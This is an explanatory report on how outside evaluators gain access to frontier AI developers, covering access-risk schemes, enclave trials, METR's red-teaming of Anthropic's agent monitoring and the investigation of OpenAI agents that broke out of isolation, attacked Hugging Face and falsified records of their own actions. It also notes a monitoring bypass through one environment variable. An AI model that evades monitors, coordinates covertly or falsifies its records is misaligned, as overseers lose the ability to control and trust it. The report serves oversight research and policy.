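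A third scheme concerns what a developer risks by granting access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. Their access–risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. "High" means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" access makes the harm easier, and "low" access contributes only a little or indirectly. Part of the matrix looks like this:

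| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
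| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall. They also warn about access that continues after an evaluation ends, and about stolen passwords and keys, which make almost every other risk worse.

They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, but leaks do happen. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The matrix fails to compare evaluators with other users. For example, it rates queries "high" for bypassing safeguards, but any customer can send queries once a model is on sale. An evaluator adds the most risk before release, or when it has tools that customers lack.

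Under all three schemes, deeper access can improve an evaluation and requires stronger protection, but the schemes' definitions differ. Hurel and colleagues borrow the names AL1 to AL3 but place raw reasoning traces and system prompts at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. If an agreement promised "AL1 access" without listing its contents, the developer and the evaluator could disagree in good faith about whether the evaluator may read the model's reasoning.

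The schemes also differ on access to staff. Brundage and colleagues count staff interviews as a form of access, alongside internal records. Charnock and colleagues treat staff time mostly as a burden and suggest that the developer appoint a liaison. The RUSI matrix has no row for conversations, although an evaluator may learn more from an engineer who talks freely than from documents.

### What staff know but have not written down

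Much of this unwritten knowledge is about how to get the best performance from a model. For long tasks, a model works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, stores its notes and selects its next input. Changing the scaffold can considerably change the same model's performance. An engineer who has used the model for months may know that it performs worse when given a long list of tools, or that it checks its work only if the instructions require a test first.

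Small improvements of this kind add up over a long task. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it will complete the task about 36% of the time. If a better scaffold raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model will complete the task about 82% of the time. An evaluator with the poorer scaffold could report in good faith that the model usually fails.

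Staff also know where the records are incomplete. A developer may keep logs of what its models do inside the company, but the logging may have failed for a week or never covered one team's work. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, some of the transcripts were missing.

The gaps may not be random. Suppose a developer runs a model in 10,000 sessions and finds 19 incidents in the logs, but has no logs for 500 sessions that crashed. If strange behaviour makes a crash more likely, the missing sessions may be the worst ones. If one in ten of them contained an incident, the true total would be 69. The evaluator would have little reason to suspect this unless someone told it that crashed sessions leave no log.

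Evaluators also need to know which past results to distrust. The scores in a table all look equally reliable, but the people who produced them may have little confidence in one, perhaps because the grading program marked some correct answers wrong or someone ran the test with an old system prompt. An evaluator who gets a similar score may think the two results confirm each other, when both contain the same mistake.

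Staff could write some of this down, and an evaluator should ask them to. But they will cover only the questions they think of, and skilled engineers, like Polanyi's cyclists, may not know exactly what they are doing right. Lawyers may also review a document meant for outsiders, and they would probably cut a remark such as "I never quite believed that result". By the time the document is approved, the developer may have a new checkpoint that needs different instructions.

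In a conversation, the evaluator can show an engineer a failed run and ask what looks wrong. Within a minute, the engineer may spot a problem he would never have thought to describe. The evaluator can also notice when someone hesitates and ask why. Being able to ask again probably matters more than speaking in person, since METR's most productive exchange with Anthropic in 2025 was a series of written follow-up questions.

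Conversation has disadvantages as evidence. An engineer may misremember or be too proud of the model, and readers can't check a private remark. An evaluator should test such claims where it can and tell readers which ones it took on trust. An evaluator that learns to see the model exactly as the developer's staff do may also pick up their blind spots. The case for conversation rests largely on experience and on research in other industries, so it is hard to say how many errors conversation prevents in AI evaluation.

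Evaluators also have know-how that developers lack. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a team that includes experts in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make AI systems fail. The team works closely with Anthropic and OpenAI to find vulnerabilities and strengthen safeguards. Hurel and colleagues report that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. This experience allows its staff to notice when a model behaves oddly compared with other companies' models. A developer's staff rarely get to study a rival's unreleased model.

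Developers have reason to worry about that experience. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator that works with several developers could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge from one to another. Even if a non-disclosure agreement forbids a researcher to describe one company's methods to a competitor, she may still use a technique she learned there when she designs her next test.

### Secrets on both sides

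Evaluators also have secrets, above all their test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation (2025)* argues that an effective evaluation must protect both the developer's secrets and the evaluator's, and that current methods protect the evaluator's least.

A developer's promise not to log test questions may not be enough. An evaluator who uses the developer's usual interface still sends the questions as readable text, and they could end up in the training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. It also cites 2026 research showing that such leaks raise scores, with a larger effect for larger models. A leaked test of dangerous knowledge could make a model look more capable than it is. A leaked test of good conduct would be worse, because it could make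 the model look safer than it is.

With an open model, the evaluator can avoid this by downloading the weights and running its tests on its own computers. Developers of closed models are understandably unwilling to share such valuable files. *Double Blind Evals* reports no known case in which an external evaluator received a readable copy of frontier weights so that it could keep its questions secret.

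A secure enclave, a protected computing environment, may let each side keep its secret. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also produces a signed "fingerprint" of the software running inside, which both sides can check against the software they agreed to use. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying data without seeing it, combines enclaves with other privacy techniques. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems (2025)* also lists zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

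### The enclave trial

In 2024, OpenMined tried an enclave with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Anthropic and UK AISI each set up a server. Anthropic's held GPT-2, an old public model that stood in for its secret ones. UK AISI's held five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset that stood in for a secret test.
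2. Each side also supplied a mock version of its material, with the same format but invented contents.
3. OpenMined's software ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, using an NVIDIA H100 chip. The two servers and the enclave then opened connections to one another.
4. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the mock versions. The researcher submitted it with rules on what data the code could use, who could see the results and how the code would run.
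5. Anthropic and UK AISI reviewed the code and the rules, could check the enclave's fingerprint, and signed their approval.
6. The servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave through an encrypted channel. The enclave ran the test and returned the results only to the researcher.
7. The enclave deleted what remained and shut down.

The procedure worked for a small test. It took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the other 96% of the time preparing and approving the evaluation. The enclave technology slows the main chip by less than 5%.

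The trial had considerable limits. Nobody had real secrets to protect, and the researcher could see GPT-2's full architecture, which a developer would want to hide in a current model. A large model would need many chips, and the timing of the signals between them might leak information about the model. The participants found the process too technical and wanted a simple sign that the result was secure, like the padlock in a web browser.

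A later test used information that was actually secret. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute had evaluated one of its Gemini Flash-Lite models in an enclave. AVERI used unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI tests, while the Singaporean institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the model's responses.

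The method also lets each side hide parts of its code. The enclave lets this hidden code use only approved functions that can't send data out, so neither side has to read the other's hidden code to know that it won't leak their secrets. Anyone can also rebuild most of the enclave's software from public source code and check that its fingerprint matches.

This arrangement needs less trust than a promise not to log questions, but it still needs some. An enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer work together against them. In the Gemini test, Google provided both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chip manufacturers not to help Google. An enclave also doesn't show by itself that the model inside is the one the developer will release. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that Google had already released, so it didn't show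 how the method would work for a new flagship model in the weeks before launch.

Secrecy also makes it harder to share tacit knowledge. If the model gives a strange answer inside the enclave, the developer's engineers can't explain it, because they can't see the question. The evaluator could show them a few questions, but couldn't then use those questions in later tests.

### What an access agreement can specify

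An agreement can specify most of the technical access if it lists the items instead of relying on a label such as "black-box". It can also set out the protections a developer wants in return. Hurel and colleagues suggest clauses that end access on a fixed date, require the evaluator to delete data, and require it to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours. They assign all these clauses to the developer and the evaluator jointly.

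| What the evaluator needs | What the agreement can specify | What it can't secure |
|---|---|---|
| Versions without refusal training | The exact version, with classifiers on and off | That staff will notice a fault in it |
| Reasoning traces | Full traces instead of summaries | That the traces show everything behind an answer |
| Checkpoints | A list of versions and the right to test several | Advice on which are worth testing |
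| Internals | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning or activations | The skill to interpret them |
| Documents | Named documents, unredacted, by a certain date | Doubts that the writers left out |
| Computing power | A minimum number of runs | A correct forecast of how many an odd result will need |
| Time | A minimum period that restarts if the model changes | Useful help during that period |
| People | A liaison, regular meetings and the right to contact staff privately | Candour, curiosity and unprompted warnings |
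| Secrecy of test questions | No logging, or the use of an enclave | Help with answers that the developer can't see |

The items in the last column would be as hard to enforce as a promise of "useful answers", but an agreement can still make it easier for staff to be candid. It can let them answer questions without asking a manager each time, protect them from punishment for what they say in good faith, and separate what an evaluator may learn from what it may publish. Engineers are more likely to admit that they distrust a result if they know the report won't attribute the remark to them.

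## February to August 2026: evaluators begin to work inside the companies

An evaluator who works in a developer's offices can ask an engineer about an odd result as soon as it appears, and can examine systems that the developer would be reluctant to open to a remote evaluator. A METR researcher worked this way at Anthropic in March 2026, as did three investigators at OpenAI that summer. Between those two projects, METR published a report on the risks from AI agents inside four companies, all of which had shared unreleased models and private information.

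### Three weeks at Anthropic

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's visit to Anthropic as the first embedded evaluation of a frontier developer's internal systems. In an embedded evaluation, outsiders work within the developer, ideally with about the same access to systems, documents and staff as employees who do similar work. Earlier evaluators had mostly tested a model checkpoint from their own offices. They could learn what the model could do, but not whether the company would notice if it misbehaved on the company's own computers.

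Anthropic's staff use AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and the company runs systems that monitor them for harmful actions. An Anthropic employee proposed that METR test these systems. David Rein of METR then spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and some related security systems. According to METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access, and its staff answered questions and offered feedback throughout. He found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had fixed by 26 March, when METR announced the exercise. METR said none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

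Anthropic received Rein's full 26-page report, and some of METR's staff received a redacted version. The public got three paragraphs, followed in May by more detailed findings in METR's report on the four companies. The delay had a good reason, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses could help an attacker. But until May, outsiders had to accept METR's reassurance about Anthropic's claims without seeing the evidence, and even Rein's colleagues didn't have the full text to use in challenging him.

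This was a fairly easy test of a relationship based on trust. Anthropic learned about faults it would want to repair anyway, so it had little reason to obstruct the work, and the public report was too short to embarrass it much. The two organisations also had other dealings, and METR lists four publications involving Anthropic between 12 March and 19 May 2026, including reviews of two of the company's risk reports. Each project probably made the next easier to arrange and gave METR more to lose if the relationship went wrong.

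Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that a single evaluator examined a narrow range of activity for a short time. The exercise also depended on an employee's initiative. METR ended its announcement by inviting other developers to get in touch.

### Secrets within METR

METR routinely limits what its own staff know. Its six levels of confidentiality cover unreleased models, relationships with developers, policy work and funding. Documents and chat channels are labelled with their level, and nobody can share a document outside METR without marking it for release. For each evaluation, METR makes a copy of its testing and analysis code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. Even when two researchers both know which company supplied the model codenamed "playful-panda", they call the company "playful-panda lab".

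The policy also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry's title appearing on the screen outside a meeting room or a bet on a public prediction market revealing inside knowledge. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, reviews each one, and praises people who handle secrets carefully.

These habits make it less risky for a developer to trust METR. The developer can't listen to METR's private conversations, and it knows that METR also works with its competitors. If only a few people at METR know about a model, their colleagues can't carelessly reveal it, and an intruder who breaks into one person's account will find less. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examined the design of its security controls.

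METR gives up some openness in exchange for this trust. Its staff may use only public information when they comment on developers. They may say that one company's model outperformed another's in METR's tests, but the policy asks them not to say that no company has anything close to a certain ability, except in official communications. A researcher who has seen several unreleased models may be the person best able to correct a false rumour about them, but she has to keep quiet. If METR says nothing about a new model, the public can't tell whether its researchers were reassured, were alarmed or never had access.

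Secrecy within METR also makes it harder for staff to check each other's work. Someone who has never seen a model's answers is less likely to notice that a colleague has misread them. METR could reduce this problem by giving one experienced reviewer access to every evaluation, but that person would know the secrets of several competing companies.

### Four companies in one report

METR's reputation for keeping secrets probably helped it persuade four competitors to join the same study. In November 2025, METR announced a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI across each company, instead of testing one model at a time, and to combine the results in public reports on the industry. Its pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

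In the study, METR examined whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving.

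METR then wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and could ask for a fact to be published anonymously. Before approving any facts for publication, it could also leave the study without METR telling anyone, an option called silent exit.

Once the companies had approved the facts, METR wrote the public report. It sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date as a courtesy, not for approval, and made some minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. Under the agreements, a company could withhold a fact but could not veto the report. METR had less freedom in its earlier review of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss. The non-disclosure agreement for that work required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its entire public summary. METR (2025) disclosed this when it published the summary that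 October.

The companies released their facts before they could read the public report, so they could not make their consent depend on its conclusions. This gave METR some protection, but the companies had seen the private reports and probably had some idea of what METR would say.

METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It tentatively planned a similar study for late 2026.

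The report begins with a redaction summary, which says that the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it calls this judgement subjective. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported key claims, and METR did not think these cuts required a warning. The cuts mainly affect sceptical readers, who might have found those details the most convincing.

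### What METR chose not to write

METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the study. This was one reason METR offered silent exit, and it made METR less willing to contest redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stands by its conclusions. One reader of the summary replied that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

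Silent exit most distorts a study's findings about the industry as a whole. Suppose six companies join a study and two have serious weaknesses. If one of those two leaves, the report will find serious weaknesses at one company in five instead of one in three, even if everything it says about the remaining companies is accurate. There is no evidence that any company left METR's study, but readers couldn't expect to see any if one had. The option to leave may also have influenced how METR treated the companies that stayed, because each could still leave while METR was writing its private report.

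METR could have prevented companies from leaving unnoticed by naming the participants at the start. Some might then have refused to join, and a study of four companies that can leave unnoticed is probably more useful than no study. This argument for withholding names is weaker for later studies, because a company that has taken part once would have to explain its absence from the next report even if METR said nothing.

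Without comparisons between companies, readers can't tell which one has the weakest safeguards, so a careful company gains little from its care. Developers keep their unwritten promises partly because they worry about their reputations, and an industry-wide report reduces that worry by spreading the embarrassment among all the participants. Companies are therefore more willing to join such a study, but they can also ignore its findings more easily.

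METR's omission of some unflattering claims may have been reasonable, since a careful author would leave out a weak and irrelevant claim. But METR doesn't say in its summary whether it was equally strict about flattering claims. This matters because if an author has five weak claims in a company's favour and five against it, and removes only those against, the report will favour the company even if everything left in it is true.

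All these pressures favour reassuring findings, so METR's unwelcome findings are more credible than its comforting ones. The companies can hardly have wanted to read that their agents might start rogue deployments, and METR published that conclusion anyway. Readers have more reason to be cautious about its view that such deployments would not be highly robust, because a company might have wanted to remove evidence against that view. METR's admission lets readers adjust for this, whereas most readers of an evaluation have to guess whether the evaluator held back, and about what.

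### The agreement with OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents, and it reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day.

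METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, joined them as a contractor. The agreement limited them to seven questions, including which models had taken part, how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide their actions. Six resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

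The agreement left out three other subjects that METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of the company's own investigation. METR had proposed that investigators be able to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without examining the origins of the behaviour, the investigators could describe what the agents had done but had little chance of explaining how they became willing to do it.

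Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices but couldn't search its systems themselves. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they say that they had to request each additional set of data, which requires knowing that a record exists before asking for it. They also couldn't put questions to the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.

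### Two days that became six

OpenAI and the investigators planned a single visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The investigators relied mainly on messages between the agents and on transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They began with about 80 transcripts and asked for more. OpenAI supplied about 200 more, but the full record of the messages arrived late on the last day.

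| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators learned about their data |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | They didn't know how OpenAI had selected the transcripts or how much was missing |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | OpenAI had searched for signs of intrusion; the set seemed to contain only a minority of the relevant activity |
| 15–16 August | 1,196 from a broader search, overlapping with the earlier set | The combined set of about 1,300 captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |

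The investigators found the gap by choosing 100 messages at random and searching their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. With so small a sample, the true share of attack messages whose writers were in the transcripts could plausibly have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but the result suggested that most of the relevant transcripts were missing.

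OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six of the 15. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages clearly about the attack. It estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the activity, which confirmed their suspicion.

They had tried to get fuller data before the second visit. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a detailed list of what they would need, but said they would continue without it if they could describe the limitations in their report. OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take substantial extra time. In the draft they submitted on 7 August, the evaluators warned that they might have missed important events. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed the gap and invited them back to see more complete data.

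OpenAI may have been collecting the data anyway, but the warning would have appeared in the published report, which gave the company a reason to supply the data and make the warning unnecessary. The investigators had no right to demand more transcripts, but their freedom to tell readers what was missing may have worked almost as well. A developer can grant that freedom without revealing any secrets.

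The extra data changed the findings. On the third visit, the investigators learned that some agents had falsified small parts of the records of their own actions. They estimated that this had happened in about 7% of the transcripts. They also learned that a word that often appeared in the agents' messages, which they had thought referred to a phase of a project, was an agent's name. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the report would have missed both.

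Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, and the investigators couldn't completely rule out that agents had altered the message records before OpenAI copied them.

### Help from staff and from the model under investigation

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming, even though the company was busy with its own inquiry. These conversations helped the investigators understand how OpenAI had assembled the data. A contractual right to interview staff would not have guaranteed such willing help.

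The three investigators could not have read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the work to AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. OpenAI did not charge for this use, which the investigators valued at about $400,000. It also raised the limit on how much text they could process per minute, and by the third visit the limit was ten times as high as at the start.

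The analysis agents missed data, made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an analysis agent described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but weren't confident they would have detected any.

In the discussion of the report on the web forum LessWrong (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*), someone asked whether OpenAI would have let the investigators use another company's model. An access agreement could settle this in advance, but the developer would have reason to object, because its transcripts would pass through a competitor's computers unless the investigators ran an open model on site.

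### Redactions, emphasis and tone

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. In most evaluations, such a right would cover only part of the report, because the evaluator can also test the public version of the model. Here almost all the evidence was non-public, so OpenAI could redact nearly every detail in the report.

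OpenAI removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version of the report. The investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed the method and exact counts behind one chart, and the investigators warn that they may have rounded the numbers in a way they are deliberately not describing.

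OpenAI sent comments or redactions on successive drafts of the investigators' report four times between 2 and 24 August. Its comments went beyond confidential information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They didn't see OpenAI's own report on the incident until the company published it on 26 August, the same day they published theirs.

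According to the redaction summary, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. This doesn't cover changes of emphasis. If an author moves an alarming paragraph from the first page to an appendix, or replaces "serious" with "notable", the information is still there, but fewer readers will be alarmed. Some of OpenAI's suggestions may well have made the report clearer and more accurate. A published list of the substantial changes would have let readers judge their effect.

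Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that two "independent testing organizations" had released their own analysis. That is accurate, but someone who read only that description might not guess how much say OpenAI had in the text. Cotra also published a personal essay that week, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which called the attack a major warning and possibly the last one. She stressed that these were her own opinions. In a separate essay, an investigator can express alarm without negotiating the tone with the company, although she presumably still has to protect its secrets.

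### The fear of discouraging the next invitation

Wijk and colleagues write that they knew while working that their report might make developers less willing to bring in outsiders after a serious incident. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims and praise OpenAI for involving them while its own inquiry was still under way.

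The investigators wanted developers to keep inviting outside researchers in general, not just them. Even someone who never expected to work with OpenAI again could have held back for this reason. A developer could ease an evaluator's worry about its own next invitation by promising several years of access, but that wouldn't remove the broader motive, and neither would replacing METR with another evaluator or paying it differently.

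It is also hard to say they were wrong to consider it. If a blunt report would teach the public slightly more about this incident but persuade two other companies to investigate their next incidents alone, a public-spirited investigator might reasonably choose milder wording. But readers can't know how much milder it was, and a developer that understands this reasoning can benefit from it without making a threat. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

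Several readers on LessWrong thought the terms were unacceptable. One argued that nobody in another industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the investigators again. This reader thought the investigators had done a great job under the circumstances, but that OpenAI had gained the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when the data proved inadequate, and that the result was much better than having only the company's account.

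The evidence fits both views. OpenAI had no apparent duty to admit the investigators, and it let them correct a serious gap in their data. But it also chose the period they could examine, agreed to only some of the questions they wanted to ask, and commented on every major draft. A more generous developer might have offered better terms, but the investigators would still have had to worry about what the next developer would think of their report.

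Some critics therefore want investigators to have a right of access. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejects the argument that trade secrets make this impossible. In AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she points out that outsiders gain access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect. One of the LessWrong readers wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The board's authority comes from law, so its investigators can criticise an aircraft manufacturer without fear of being shut out of the next investigation.

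## September and October 2026: bargaining over embedded evaluation

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised outside evaluators a kind of access that no law required. The promises were general, and the companies then had to settle the details with evaluators in private.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. Most of his plan depended on other companies or governments, but Anthropic could take one step alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later described this step as "embedded evaluators with employee-like access" and said that Anthropic had committed to it "voluntarily and unilaterally".

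The September essay proposed giving evaluators desks in Anthropic's offices, entry badges, company laptops and permissions similar to those of the company's internal risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could also approach employees directly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists their tasks as checking whether the company followed its own safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, although a bank doesn't choose its supervisors.

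Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic could still redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he also promised independent evaluators employee-level access to OpenAI's systems. Days later, Reuters reports, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

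The promises were public, so anyone could compare the eventual terms with what the two men had said. But the promises left terms undefined. "Employee-like" depends on which employee, and "commercially sensitive" could cover most of what an evaluator sees at a company whose value rests on how it trains its models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the pledge as permanent access, but when Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator later that month, the company was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

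The US government left these details to the companies. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports, but the accord contained no rules for how the reviews should work.

### Seven questions for an agreement

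The fullest public design for embedded evaluation was *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published after the pledges by Charnock and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It identifies seven questions for a developer and an evaluator to settle before work begins.

| Question | Main options | GovAI recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What may evaluators examine? | The monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended), or other subjects | At least monitoring, restrictions and alignment |
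| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff or documents | All of these, with the access of comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | For a fixed period, until they meet agreed criteria, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, with a targeted investigation after a serious incident or major change |
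| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all four before work begins |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review happened, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, an oversight body, or a government | The senior employee, then the board or another oversight body if necessary |

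A flaw that METR found during its three weeks at Anthropic is one of the better arguments for giving evaluators access to working systems. METR found that changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on, made Anthropic's software misclassify its agents' activity, so much of that activity could escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A remote evaluator working on a copy of the system might never have found the flaw, because the copy might not have had it.

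The recommendation on access is parity, meaning that the evaluator should be able to see whatever a comparable employee sees. The contract then doesn't have to list every log and database, and if staff receive a new monitoring tool, the evaluator receives it too. But GovAI's paper names two possible comparators, internal risk assessors and senior alignment researchers, and a company may give them quite different permissions, so an agreement would have to specify the role. Parity also doesn't help when the developer's own staff lack access, as with the model that OpenAI withdrew from its researchers after the attack on Hugging Face.

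Under these terms, an evaluator could ask for further information during the work. The developer would have to grant any relevant request unless it had a specific reason to refuse and told the evaluator what it was. This is weaker than a right to the information, but a company may hesitate to refuse on flimsy grounds when the evaluator's next public report will describe the limits of the evaluation.

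Continuous evaluation is convenient, since nobody has to negotiate a new contract after each incident. It also removes a source of bias, because a developer that decides each time whether to invite an evaluator can do so when it expects good results. But evaluators who spend years with the same engineers may come to like them too much to criticise them, and replacing the evaluators regularly would waste what they have learned. GovAI's paper suggests that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere could review the findings. The developer would then have to let them see more than the redacted report that David Rein's colleagues at METR received.

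Each quarterly report would describe the evaluator's methods, findings, evidence and uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer hadn't yet addressed. The evaluator would have editorial control and would state whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. The developer would then publish a response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

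Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let the developer block the findings while the purpose and dates of the review remained public. Readers would learn more from this than from the silent exit in METR's four-company study, because they would know that a review had taken place and produced no report. However, Charnock and colleagues don't include the clause in their final recommendations, and they call for guarantees that developers can't block publication.

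GovAI's paper mentions OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as possible oversight bodies for serious or unresolved concerns. METR's public account of its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for taking concerns to such a body, but Anthropic repaired one monitoring fault less than 24 hours after METR found it. A formal procedure would matter more if an evaluator recommended something expensive, such as delaying a model. The paper doesn't examine which concerns are serious enough to go to the board, so the parties are left to negotiate that threshold.

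### The terms that evaluators and OpenAI proposed

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI. Charnock and colleagues attribute similar conditions to the AI Evaluator Forum, including full editorial control for evaluators and a ban on payments that depend on results.

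Apollo Research and METR made more specific proposals about what an evaluator should study. Apollo Research proposed "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine the later stages of a model's training as well as the finished product. METR proposed three studies. The first would analyse a developer's internal incidents and investigate whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The second would examine whether the company's agents could get away with serious harm, and the third would measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

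| Proposal | Access | Control of findings | Independence and protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's paper | Parity with comparable staff, and reasons for any refusal | The evaluator has editorial control; the developer may redact narrowly defined sensitive information | Disclosure of conflicts, no payment tied to findings, and legal protection for agreed tests |
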